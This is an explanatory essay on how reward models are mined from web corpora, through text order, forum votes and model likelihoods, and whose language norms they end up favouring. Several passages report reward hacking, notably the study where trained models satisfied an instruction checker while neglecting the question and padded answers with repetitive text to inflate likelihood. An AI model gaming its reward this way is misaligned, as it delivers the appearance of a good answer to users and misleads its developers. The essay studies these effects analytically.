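# Whose norms get encoded when rewards are mined from web corpora

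## What it means to learn a reward from web text

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that rates how good the response is. Developers use these scores to choose among a language model's answers and to train the model to give answers that score higher. Traditionally, paid annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to reproduce their choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this method to language models, started from the premise that for tasks of this kind "we can only learn about the reward by asking humans".

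Some recent work trains reward models without human labels. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on mathematical web pages. Two models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs did better in most tests, but the web-trained model matched or beat at least one of them in several. A web-mined reward like this comes from text or traces already on the web, rather than from people hired to compare answers. But people wrote the text and other people decided which of it to collect, so the habits and tastes of either group can affect the score.

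### From a pair of answers to a score

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, called the backbone, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. They then train the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For example, given the prompt "How do I fix a dripping tap?", one response might list the steps in order, while the other tells how the writer's uncle once fixed his. If an annotator prefers the list, it is marked chosen and the story is marked rejected.

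The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of chosen − score of rejected

The Bradley–Terry loss is −log P, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If the list scores 1.2 and the story 0.2, then the difference d is 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The gradient on the scores is proportional to 1 − P, so training adjusts the scores more strongly when a pair is in the wrong order.

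The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses. The formula also has no term for the reason behind a choice. The annotator may have liked the list because its advice was sound or because it looked like a manual. If manual-like answers win often enough across the training pairs, manual-like text will score higher, even where the advice is no better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt whether any true numerical reward exists when comparisons are the only data.

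### How the score steers another model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it in three steps: sample N answers to a prompt, score each one, and return the highest-scoring one. The model that writes the answers does not change.

Because only the ranking matters, a tiny but consistent preference can have a large effect. Suppose a model answers the tap question in one of two dialects with equal probability, the answers are otherwise equally good, and the reward model adds a hundredth of a point for one dialect. With N = 4, the user sees the other dialect only if all four samples use it, which happens one time in 16. With N = 16, it happens one time in 65,536. Real answers also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect.

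Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-N, with a well-chosen N, is optimal at producing answers that win comparisons, provided that the reward model rarely misorders typical pairs. As N grows, however, the method increasingly selects answers that score well but are poor, a problem known as reward hacking. Their analysis concerns errors against a true reward in general, and a reward model's consistent preference for one way of writing would be one such error.

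Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with a strength β, for drifting away from the original model. The ideal result has a simple form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give in slightly different notation:

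new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here the size of a preference matters. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88 to 12. In practice, the algorithm can enlarge small gaps. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which both Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used, scores a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread. If the answers in a group differ only by a dialect bonus, the division makes that bonus as large as a real difference in quality would have been.

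Reward models also help to make training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists rejection sampling among their uses. In this method, a developer samples many answers, ranks them by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones for further training. A preference in the scores can then remain in the dataset after the reward model is no longer used.

### What a web corpus is

A web corpus begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, is the usual starting point. Much of a crawl is useless for training. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) mentions privacy policies repeated across sites, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. Developers therefore apply quality filters. Some filters are rules, such as dropping any page that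 contains a word on a blocklist. Others are classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to reference texts, often Wikipedia, books and news. Developers then mix the remaining pages with other sources in proportions they choose.

Text that researchers describe as raw has usually been filtered already. Fan and colleagues call their documents raw and uncurated, but they took them from two collections of mathematical pages that others had selected from Common Crawl, and they used the subset of each with the higher quality rating. The samples they print are a page of geometry exercises and a forum thread about a principle in optics.

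### Three places to find a reward

Web-mined rewards draw on the order of the text, on traces that readers leave, such as votes, or on the probabilities of a pretrained model. Fan and colleagues treated the passage that followed a piece of text as chosen and passages from elsewhere as rejected. Wang and colleagues paired forum answers and marked the one with more net votes as chosen.

Using a language model's probabilities as a reward requires no pairs and no new training. The model assigns a probability to every next token, and therefore to every complete response. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that these probabilities already contain a reward function. The proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. It shows that finding the reward that best explains a set of texts is the same optimisation problem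 as learning to predict their next tokens. The score for a whole response is a constant times the logarithm of its probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because that term is the same for any two answers to one prompt, the more probable answer scores higher. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) derives a similar score, the average log-probability of a response.

Li and colleagues report that their reward outperformed the common method of using a language model as a judge, and that it could surpass reward models trained on human labels. They also state that it gives higher scores to responses that are frequent in the training data. For example, "Let's move the meeting to an earlier time" means the same as "Let's prepone the meeting", which is ordinary Indian English. If a model gives the first sentence, say, 100 times the probability of the second, the gap in log-probability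 is 4.6. With the constant set to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula turns that gap into a 99 per cent chance that the first sentence wins. The method's guarantee assumes that the training text came from an expert who was already acting optimally on the reward one hopes to recover, but in a web corpus the people who wrote the most take the place of that expert.

Pretraining and reward learning are also becoming less distinct. *RLP* (2025) adds a reward to pretraining for the reasoning a model produces before it predicts the text. The method needs no external checker and works on any text, including web crawls.

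### Norms, varieties, genres and ideologies

A norm is a standard of what people commonly do (a descriptive norm) or of what they approve of (an injunctive norm). The two can differ. For example, many recipe pages open with a long personal story, though plenty of readers wish they didn't. Text order and model probabilities reflect what writers did, so they are evidence of descriptive norms. Votes are closer to the injunctive norms of the people who vote. When either is used as a reward, training pushes a model towards the high-scoring answer whether the score reflects approval or only frequency, so a common answer is treated as a better one.

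A language variety, such as a dialect, is a form of a language tied to a region or a social group. Indian English is one, and so is African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed English of many, though not all, Black Americans. In AAL, "She be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now. Mainstream US English, the variety that American schools and newspapers treat as standard, needs an adverb to draw the same distinction.

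A genre is a kind of text defined by its purpose. Recipes use commands ("chop the onions"), while news reports describe events in the third person. One writer can produce both in the same language variety. But genre and variety may still be correlated in a corpus. If a variety appears mostly in casual chat, a reward that gives low scores to chat will also give low scores to that variety.

A language ideology is a shared and usually unstated belief about which ways of using language are better. One example is the belief that "She be working" is a mistake, when it follows a different rule. Gururangan and colleagues, who take the term from sociolinguistics, argue that building a corpus always involves adopting a language ideology, because selecting texts means valuing some over others. The appropriate ideology depends on what the corpus is for, so they conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

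### Where someone's norms can enter

The norms encoded in a mined reward depend on who writes the text, what the crawler collects, what the filter keeps, how researchers build the pairs, and which backbone model they start from.

People contribute unevenly to web text. Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that a fairly small number of people produce most of it. A crawl can save only what people have put on pages it can reach, so it collects little of any language variety used mainly in speech or private messages. Filters then narrow the text further. When the same team rebuilt the quality filter behind GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, and ran it on American high school newspapers, schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores. The team measured the filter's scores, so any effect on a reward model trained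 on the filtered text is an inference.

How the pairs are built is less visible and may matter as much. A rule called the negative sampler decides where rejected responses come from, and so which differences the loss can reflect. Suppose the chosen answer to the tap question is a plumber's instructions. If the rejected text comes from a football report, topic alone separates the two. If it comes from another plumbing page, the difference must be finer. It could be the logic of the repair, but it could also be tone or dialect.

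The backbone already carries norms before any reward training. There is direct evidence of this, although it comes from reward models trained on labelled preferences. Christian and colleagues examined how such models score single-word answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but did not close. They found the same split in the pretrained models' probabilities. Fan and colleagues built their reward models on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so these probably inherited something similar, but they tested for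 accuracy, safety and mathematics, not for this effect.

### What changes when the annotators go

The case for removing annotators is reasonable. Hired judges are expensive, disagree with one another, and make mistakes. Fan and colleagues suggest that pipelines without them could be "potentially less biased". A corpus may also hold the work of far more people than any annotation team could employ. Wang and colleagues found some supporting evidence on style. Their vote-trained models became more neutral about features such as length as training increased, while some of the human and AI judgements they tested against favoured particular styles.

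Random disagreement averages out as the data grows, but more text from the same sources only reinforces a bias in the corpus. A developer can also count, survey and instruct annotators, and replace them if they turn out to be unrepresentative. Someone who wrote up a tap repair in 2009 was not judging anything, and nobody can ask what they meant. Those writers, whoever built the filter, and the researchers who chose the corpus and the sampler now make the decisions that annotators used to make.

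Annotators still have some influence. Wang and colleagues tried three forums and kept Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, because the reward model trained on it did best on public benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, the right answers come from chatbot users' choices, and in one they come mainly from GPT-4's labels, with human checks. Fan and colleagues likewise used accuracy on *RewardBench 2* to compare corpora and ways of cutting up the text. In both projects, judgements about which answer is better influenced which part of the web became the reward.

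## How a passage and its continuation become a reward

A program can turn the order of text on a web page into comparisons without asking anyone which text is better. Fan and colleagues did this with mathematical pages. Their training objective is simple enough that we can derive what an ideal model would learn from it, including whether it would score a rare way of writing lower merely for being rare.

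### From a stream of text to comparisons

Fan and colleagues join their documents into one stream of tokens and cut it into chunks of 1,536. The first 512 tokens of each chunk become the prompt, and the other 1,024 become the chosen response. Because the chunks have a fixed length, a cut can split a sentence, and a chunk can begin in one document and end in another.

One page in the corpus has an exercise on finding the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a space diagonal of 56 feet. If the page were cut right after the question, the chosen response would start with the answer, 16 feet, and continue with the site's request for corrections and its list of similar exercises, because these also followed on the page.

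The rejected responses come from the same batch, the group of chunks that the model processes together. In a batch of 32, each prompt's own continuation is the chosen response and the other 31 continuations are rejected, which makes 992 comparisons. Each continuation is therefore chosen for one prompt and rejected for the other 31, so a rejection means only that the passage is wrong for that prompt.

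The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over all these comparisons:

loss = average of −log P(own continuation beats another one, given the prompt)

Because this loss depends only on differences between scores, the scores can drift and become extreme. Fan and colleagues therefore add a centering term, 0.01 times the average squared score, which pulls all scores towards zero. Centering matters most in best-of-N selection, where one greatly overrated answer is enough to spoil the result. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, selection with the centered model improved accuracy by up to 5.2 points, compared with 2.8 without centering. As N grew, the uncentered model eventually did worse than picking at random.

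The corpus is small. Each public dataset in Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* collection has about 7,000 chunks, or 11 million tokens, according to the collection's page. One pass in batches of 32 gives about 217,000 comparisons.

### What the training improved

With Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the backbone, average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* rose by up to 7.7 points, and accuracy on its maths questions by up to 16.1. The starting point was low. Across five random seeds, the same backbone with an untrained head averaged about 26 per cent. Fan and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time:

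| Set-up | Maths | Safety | Other subsets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipe: FineMath, batch of 32, cuts anywhere | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| InfiMM-WebMath instead of FineMath | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |

These are peak gains in percentage points. The columns evidently peaked at different times, since the overall gain in the last row is smaller than any of its parts.

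Batch size matters because it sets the number of rejected continuations for each prompt (7, 15 or 31). A larger batch makes it more likely that at least one of them closely resembles the right answer. Fan and colleagues argue that continuations from one mathematical corpus share topic, register, formatting and vocabulary, so the model has to attend to whether a continuation follows from its prompt. They also attribute the effect of mid-sentence cuts to harder comparisons. But the version that kept sentences whole also packed them into blocks of uneven length, so the two runs differ in more than where the text was cut.

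The argument about shared register is only partly convincing. If the geometry exercises and the optics thread that Fan and colleagues print were in the same batch, the model could match the thread to its continuation from the usernames alone. It probably learns, in part, to keep to the genre of the prompt.

The people who wrote these pages influenced the model beyond mathematics. Training on their exercises and forum threads changed how it ranked answers to harmful requests, as the safety column shows. The model may have become better at judging coherence, or habits of mathematical writing may have carried over, and the tests do not separate the two explanations.

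### How much an untrained head achieves

The best evidence that the reward is useful comes from reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues trained two Llama models to solve maths problems, using only the scores from their strongest reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the reward. The control was the same Qwen backbone with a randomly initialised scoring head and no reward training.

| Source of the reward | 3B actor, MATH | 3B actor, GSM8K | 8B actor, MATH | 8B actor, GSM8K |
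|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.268 | 0.789 | 0.423 | 0.876 |
| Untrained head | 0.399 | 0.812 | 0.428 | 0.879 |
| Trained on web text | 0.420 | 0.823 | 0.437 | 0.886 |
| Better of two models trained on curated pairs | 0.439 | 0.833 | 0.465 | 0.884 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3B actor improved from 0.268 to 0.420 with the web-trained reward and to 0.399 with the untrained head. So 86 per cent of the gain (0.131 of 0.152) came without any learning from web text.

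The web-trained reward beat the control in all four comparisons, which suggests that it learned something from the text. But the margins were only 0.007 to 0.021. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the smallest margin is about nine problems.

A random head may help because it still takes the internal state of a capable network as input, and a random direction in that state can happen to separate, for example, finished solutions from rambling ones. Reinforcement learning may also improve an actor's answer format under almost any consistent reward. Fan and colleagues do not settle which of these happened.

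The control is a reason to look for the source of the reward's norms in the backbone more than in the 7,000 mathematical passages. Alibaba had already tuned this backbone to follow instructions, which usually relies on people's examples and judgements of good answers. The "no human supervision" in the paper's title refers only to the reward training, so the reward may still reflect whatever earlier annotators taught the backbone.

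Web-text training can also serve as a first stage before ordinary preference training. When Fan and colleagues trained the plain Llama backbone on a curated set of preference pairs, it gained 6.5 points on *RewardBench 2*, while their web-trained version gained 10.4. A developer might therefore use web-mined comparisons even when labelled ones are available, and any tendencies the model learned from the web could persist after training on the labelled comparisons.

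### What an ideal model would learn

The objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt and two possible responses, a and b. Let p(a) be the probability that the corpus continues this prompt with a, and q(a) the probability that the negative sampler supplies a as a rejected response. During training, a appears as chosen and b as rejected at a rate proportional to p(a) × q(b). The reverse happens at a rate proportional to p(b) × q(a). The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the actual share of wins:

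P(a wins) = p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a))

Putting the Bradley–Terry formula on the left and solving for the scores gives:

score(a) − score(b) = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))

The ideal score of a response is thus the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the corpus to its probability under the negative sampler, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved this for a closely related loss. All five had also worked on the text model.

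When the rejected responses are other continuations from the corpus, q is the probability of a response across the whole corpus. The score then measures how much more likely a response is after this prompt than in general, which statisticians call pointwise mutual information. "16 feet" scores well after the question about the room because it follows that question far more often than it follows others.

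Any quality that is equally common after every prompt cancels out of the score. Li and colleagues show this with a simple model in which each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. If the share of correct responses is the same for every prompt, the ideal score depends only on the topic, and a correct answer scores no higher than an incorrect one. Real mathematics suits the method better than this model does, because correctness depends on the prompt, as when the right height for one room is wrong for another. A general virtue such as clarity is more likely to cancel out. If 70 per cent of continuations are clear whatever the prompt, clarity contributes log(0.7/0.7), which is zero.

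### When the rejected text has a different author

The ratio includes every difference between the chosen and the rejected text, whether or not the developer cares about it. Li and colleagues tested this by training a small scoring head on a frozen vision-language model, using human-written photo captions as the chosen text and a model's captions for the same photos as the rejected text. The head scored 0.36 on a benchmark of paired answers, where guessing gives about 0.5.

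The head had learned to tell human writing from machine writing. Both answers in each benchmark pair came from models, and the more human-looking one tended to be worse. When the head picked the best of 16 captions, its choices in all four test settings mentioned objects missing from the picture more often than random picks did.

For a second head, both the chosen and the rejected captions came from the model, but the rejected ones were copies of the chosen ones with deliberate errors added. This head scored 0.689, so machine-written text was not the problem in itself.

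*StoryAlign* (2026), which trains reward models for stories, first used human-written stories as the chosen responses. The model averaged below 30 per cent on the project's benchmark. The researchers suspect that it relied on surface differences between human and machine prose, and they switched to chosen stories in which a language model had continued a human-written opening.

Rejected text that differs too much in topic also causes trouble. Li and colleagues tried using captions of other images as the rejected responses, the closest counterpart to using other continuations in a batch. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy in training but 55.9 per cent on the benchmark, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3 per cent. They attribute this to the model using length and style as a shortcut. Mathematical pages resemble one another more than captions of unrelated photographs do, which may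 be why the same kind of sampler worked better for the text model.

### Two varieties in one corpus

The formula has a definite result for rare language varieties. Suppose 99 per cent of a corpus is in variety A, such as Mainstream US English, and 1 per cent is in variety B, such as Indian English. Text in A continues in A 99.9 per cent of the time. Text in B continues in B 90 per cent of the time and otherwise switches to A. Some prompts, such as a bare equation, don't indicate a variety, and 99 per cent of their continuations are in A, the same share as in the whole corpus.

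Now compare two answers with the same content, one in each variety and each typical of its own. The negative sampler draws from the whole corpus, so 99 per cent of rejected continuations are in A. After a prompt in A, the lead of the A answer is:

log(0.999/0.99) − log(0.001/0.01) = 2.31

The same calculation for the other prompts, next to a reward that uses plain log-likelihood, gives:

| Prompt | Lead under log-likelihood | Lead under in-batch comparisons |
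|---|---|---|
| Written in A | A by 6.91 | A by 2.31 |
| Written in B | B by 2.20 | B by 6.79 |
| Reveals no variety | A by 4.60 | None |

The columns differ by 4.60 in every row, which is the logarithm of 99, the ratio of A to B in the corpus. Log-likelihood always gives A this advantage, and dividing by the sampler's probabilities removes it. The ideal contrastive reward therefore favours whichever variety the prompt makes more likely than usual, without penalising B for being rare.

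This holds even if people who write in B often switch to A. If only 5 per cent of B prompts continued in B, that would still be five times the usual rate, and the B answer would lead by 1.65, whereas under plain log-likelihood the A answer would lead by 2.94. The centering term changes the size of these effects but not their direction. With the weight Fan and colleagues used, the ideal leads after A and B prompts shrink to about 1.9 and 3.3, and the lead after a neutral prompt stays at zero.

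All of this is an inference from the objective, since Fan and colleagues did not measure how their models score dialects. It also assumes that the chosen and rejected text come from the same mix of varieties. Suppose a developer took the rejected text from a social media collection that was 20 per cent B. After a neutral prompt, the A answer would then score 3.21 higher than the B answer. The model would have learned that B is a sign of rejected text, much as the caption model learned that machine writing was.

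### Rewards made directly from likelihood

The 4.60 gap is a concern for rewards that use a language model's probabilities without any comparison, as *Generalist Reward Models* does. Li and colleagues measured a related preference for familiar wording. They edited captions while keeping them true, then compared how each scorer rated the two versions. Log-likelihood favoured the original wording 91 per cent of the time. A small head trained on captions with planted errors did so 51 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two versions are equally good. The test did not involve dialects, but a dialect also offers different words for the same content.

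Probability is still a useful sign of quality, since answers are often common because they are right. On 500 hard questions about images, choosing the most probable of 16 answers raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.648 to 0.760. The trained head reached 0.776, which was not clearly better than choosing by probability.

The problem gets worse when a model is trained to increase likelihood. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on instructions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The models learned to satisfy the checker while neglecting the question, so the researchers tried adding the response's average log-likelihood, given the question alone, to the reward. The models then wrote highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases, which raised the likelihood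 without improving the answers.

Yoon and colleagues fixed this by rewarding likelihood only within a range. Before training, they sample one answer to the question with the added constraint and one without it. A new response earns a small bonus if it passes at least one check and its likelihood falls between that of the constrained sample, the lower limit, and that of the unconstrained sample, the upper limit. Averaged over five model set-ups, constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 34.6 per cent, and quality stayed about the same. The upper limit removes the incentive for bland text, but both limits come from what the original model tends to write. A good answer in an unusual variety of the language could therefore fall below the lower limit and miss the bonus, though Yoon and colleagues did not test for this.

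Other methods score a fixed text instead of the model's own answer. The model writes some reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to a reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this needs no verifier, and that any continuation in the data can serve as the reference. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a version for fiction, which rewards a plot plan if it makes the story's actual continuation more predictable. The target is the wording on the page, so a rare variety does not compete with a common one for the same prompt. But a rare variety supplies few of the targets. In a corpus that is 99 per cent A, about 99 of every 100 targets are in A.

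How a method combines token probabilities also affects how heavily it penalizes unusual words. *RLPR* (2025) found that the likelihood of a whole reference answer was too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms, and averaged the token probabilities instead. In a 20-token answer where every token has a probability of 0.9, replacing one token with a synonym that has a probability of 0.001 lowers the length-adjusted likelihood from 0.90 to 0.64, but lowers the average only to 0.855. According to the survey, the method also subtracts the score the reference would have had without the reasoning. Like dividing by the negative sampler's probabilities, this removes some of the credit a text gets just for being common.

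A reward model trained on preference pairs can still score a response by the probability it assigns to it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) compares such models with ones that have a separate scoring head. The probability-based models relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens and often generalised worse when the wording changed. This is a reason to expect likelihood rewards to handle dialects worse than the head Fan and colleagues trained, although neither study tested this.

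### Why a real reward may still favour the common variety

The ideal score assumes unlimited data, but a rare variety has little. If 1 per cent of 7,000 passages are in variety B, B has 70 passages. Comparing each with 31 rejected continuations gives 2,170 comparisons, but the rejected text is also in B in only about 22 of them. Variety A has about 213,000 comparisons in which both texts are in A.

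The model is therefore often trained to tell the right A continuation from a wrong one, whereas for a B prompt it can nearly always find the right continuation just by recognising the variety. A reward model trained this way might correctly prefer a B answer after a B prompt and still be poor at choosing between two B answers. People who write in B would then get answers in their own variety, but those answers would be less well selected for quality. This too is an inference from the objective, and it would be fairly easy to test.

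Sparse data also gives the backbone more influence over the reward. For a neutral prompt, only about 2 in 100 comparisons are between one variety and the other. If the backbone already favours A, training has few chances to correct that preference. It could then survive reward training, as the value biases that Christian and colleagues traced to the backbone did.

A different problem arises when the rejected text comes from the same document as the chosen text. A long page can fill several chunks, and a developer may deliberately draw rejected text from the same page to make the comparisons harder. The two texts usually share a variety, so p and q are the same for that trait and it drops out of the score. After a B prompt, B's ideal lead falls from 6.79 to zero. These comparisons provide no training signal about variety in either direction, so any lean toward one variety in the backbone remains.

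There is evidence that a trait can behave this way, although it concerns length. Li and colleagues matched the word counts of the two captions in most of their pairs, and the rest differed modestly. They then trained heads on two sizes of the same backbone. The smaller model's head tended to give higher scores to shorter responses (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger model's head tended to give them to longer ones (+0.44). Matching most of the pairs on length had not made either reward independent of length. A developer who matches pairs by dialect could have the same problem.

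Overall benchmark accuracy may not reveal such a lean. Li and colleagues also trained two heads on separate parts of one set of edited captions. The heads scored 59.7 and 60.3 per cent on the main benchmark, but 72.0 and 78.4 per cent at spotting descriptions of things not in the picture. Two text rewards could likewise tie on *RewardBench 2* but treat Indian English quite differently. Testing for this would require scoring matched answers in varieties A and B after prompts written in A, prompts written in B and prompts that reveal neither.

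## How votes on public forums become a reward

The order of text on a page shows what someone wrote next, but not whether anyone liked it. Forum votes are closer to what paid annotators provide, because readers click to approve or disapprove of an answer. But no researcher chose those readers or told them what to look for, and a vote count also depends on when an answer appeared and who had already voted.

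### From two vote counts to a preference pair

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained their WorldPM reward models on forum votes. Each question becomes a prompt. A program scores each answer by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes and adding one if the asker accepted it. The program then samples two answers with different scores and marks the higher-scoring one as the chosen response. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as with labels from paid annotators.

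One published training pair comes from the physics board of Stack Exchange, where someone asks whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. The chosen answer, with 4 votes, explains in a short paragraph that everything with mass has gravity. The rejected answer, with no votes, is several times longer and is mostly about how tides slow a planet's rotation. Its writer closes with "Excuse my english please." Voters may have disliked the length, the digression, the physics or the English, and the pair doesn't record which.

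The size of the lead also disappears, so 300 votes to 2 counts the same as 3 to 2. Wang and colleagues tested whether close results make worse training data by grouping the pairs by lead, from 1–2 votes up to 11 or more, and training a model on each group. No model did consistently better across five benchmarks.

Most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer, so they produce no pair. The reward comes from questions that have at least two answers with unequal votes, which probably favours popular topics.

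### Preference model pretraining

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to reduce the number of paid comparisons needed. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on human labels. It used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the better text was a page section after an editor had undone suspected vandalism.

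Their formula for Stack Exchange gave more weight to the person who asked:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

If an accepted answer has 22 upvotes and a rival has 30, with no downvotes on either, the accepted answer wins 6 to 5 under this formula but loses 23 to 30 under the rule Wang and colleagues used. The same page can therefore yield opposite training pairs, depending on how much weight the rule gives one person's acceptance relative to the crowd's votes.

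For Reddit, Askell and colleagues used only about 50 communities that they believed had the best data, so their selection determined whose votes became labels. These included forums for science, personal finance, board games, skincare and men's fashion. Each comment included its author's username, so a model could in principle have learned that comments from certain users tend to score higher.

With 500 labelled pairs for the final task, the extra stage significantly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters. It worked better when the researchers split each comparison into two separate judgements, that one text was good and that the other was bad. This beat ordinary ranked pairs by an average of about 5 points with 500 labelled pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

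Askell and colleagues suspected that a forum's ranking often conflicts with the ranking in the later task, so the model has to unlearn the forum's ranking. They tested this on made-up symbols with an arbitrary ranking. The more they scrambled the ranking a model learned first, the more slowly it learned the correct one, and with enough scrambling it did worse than a model that had learned no ranking beforehand. The experiment supports their explanation, though it used no real forum data. If they are right, preferences learned on one forum don't represent everyone's.

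### Choosing a forum

Wang and colleagues took 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. They also trained models on separate parts of Stack Exchange. The table gives the percentage of benchmark pairs that each model ranked correctly; guessing would score 50. The first two columns cover choices made by chatbot users and questions with checkable answers. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's labels, while RewardBench and RM-Bench mix chat, reasoning and safety. ArmoRM is an existing open reward model, included for comparison.

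| Source of training pairs | Chatbot users' choices | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| Its mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Its programming board only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Its other boards only | 62.7 | 62.0 | 85.7 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 |
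| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 | 72.3 |

A reward model trained only on votes from mathematics did almost as well as one trained on votes from the whole site, even at predicting which chatbot answers ordinary users prefer. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another.

The table also supports a narrower reading, in which the preference that carries over may be Stack Exchange's standard for a good answer, which happens to be close to the standard used in the benchmarks. Changing the subject within Stack Exchange moved no score by more than 3 points, but changing the forum moved some by more than 15. The mathematics and programming boards share a question-and-answer format. They may also share relatively strict moderation, which Wang and colleagues suggest as the reason the site has so few very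 short replies.

### Is there a world preference?

Wang and colleagues describe the aim of WorldPM (World Preference Modeling) as "a unified representation of human preferences". They collected about 15 million pairs, all from Stack Exchange, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the loss on 12 test sets as the training data grew.

With more data, models of every size did steadily better on tests with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. On questions with checkable answers, the smallest model didn't improve on any set, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them. On three sets of subjective judgements, from chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, no model showed lasting improvement, and the loss sometimes rose.

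Wang and colleagues mainly blame style, since some judges had style preferences that the models were losing. To separate these preferences from the rest of the comparison, they fitted a formula that predicts each judgement from the reward gap plus differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. With style accounted for, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three sets, which supports their explanation.

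But style doesn't explain everything. Accounting for it hardly changed the results on the trained annotators' judgements, yet those results also failed to improve with more data. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that other preferences conflict as well.

A rival explanation is that people want different things, so there is no single preference to learn from a larger dataset. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70 per cent of people prefer one and 30 per cent the other, and each label comes from one random person. Even a perfect model would then be right only 70 per cent of the time, and its loss could not fall below 0.61. A flat curve at that level would mean the model had already learned all it could from the labels.

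The two explanations overlap, because liking long answers is itself a preference. In a best-of-N test, Wang and colleagues had their reward models choose among 256 answers to each question, and the chosen answers became shorter as the reward models saw more training data. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge has no such instruction, the largest model's results peaked at 0.6 million. The same reward looked better or worse depending on whether the judge also favored short answers.

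Some labels are also plainly mistaken. In one chatbot comparison, a user preferred a false proof about divisibility to a correct counterexample. WorldPM scored the counterexample 0.76 and the false proof −1.84.

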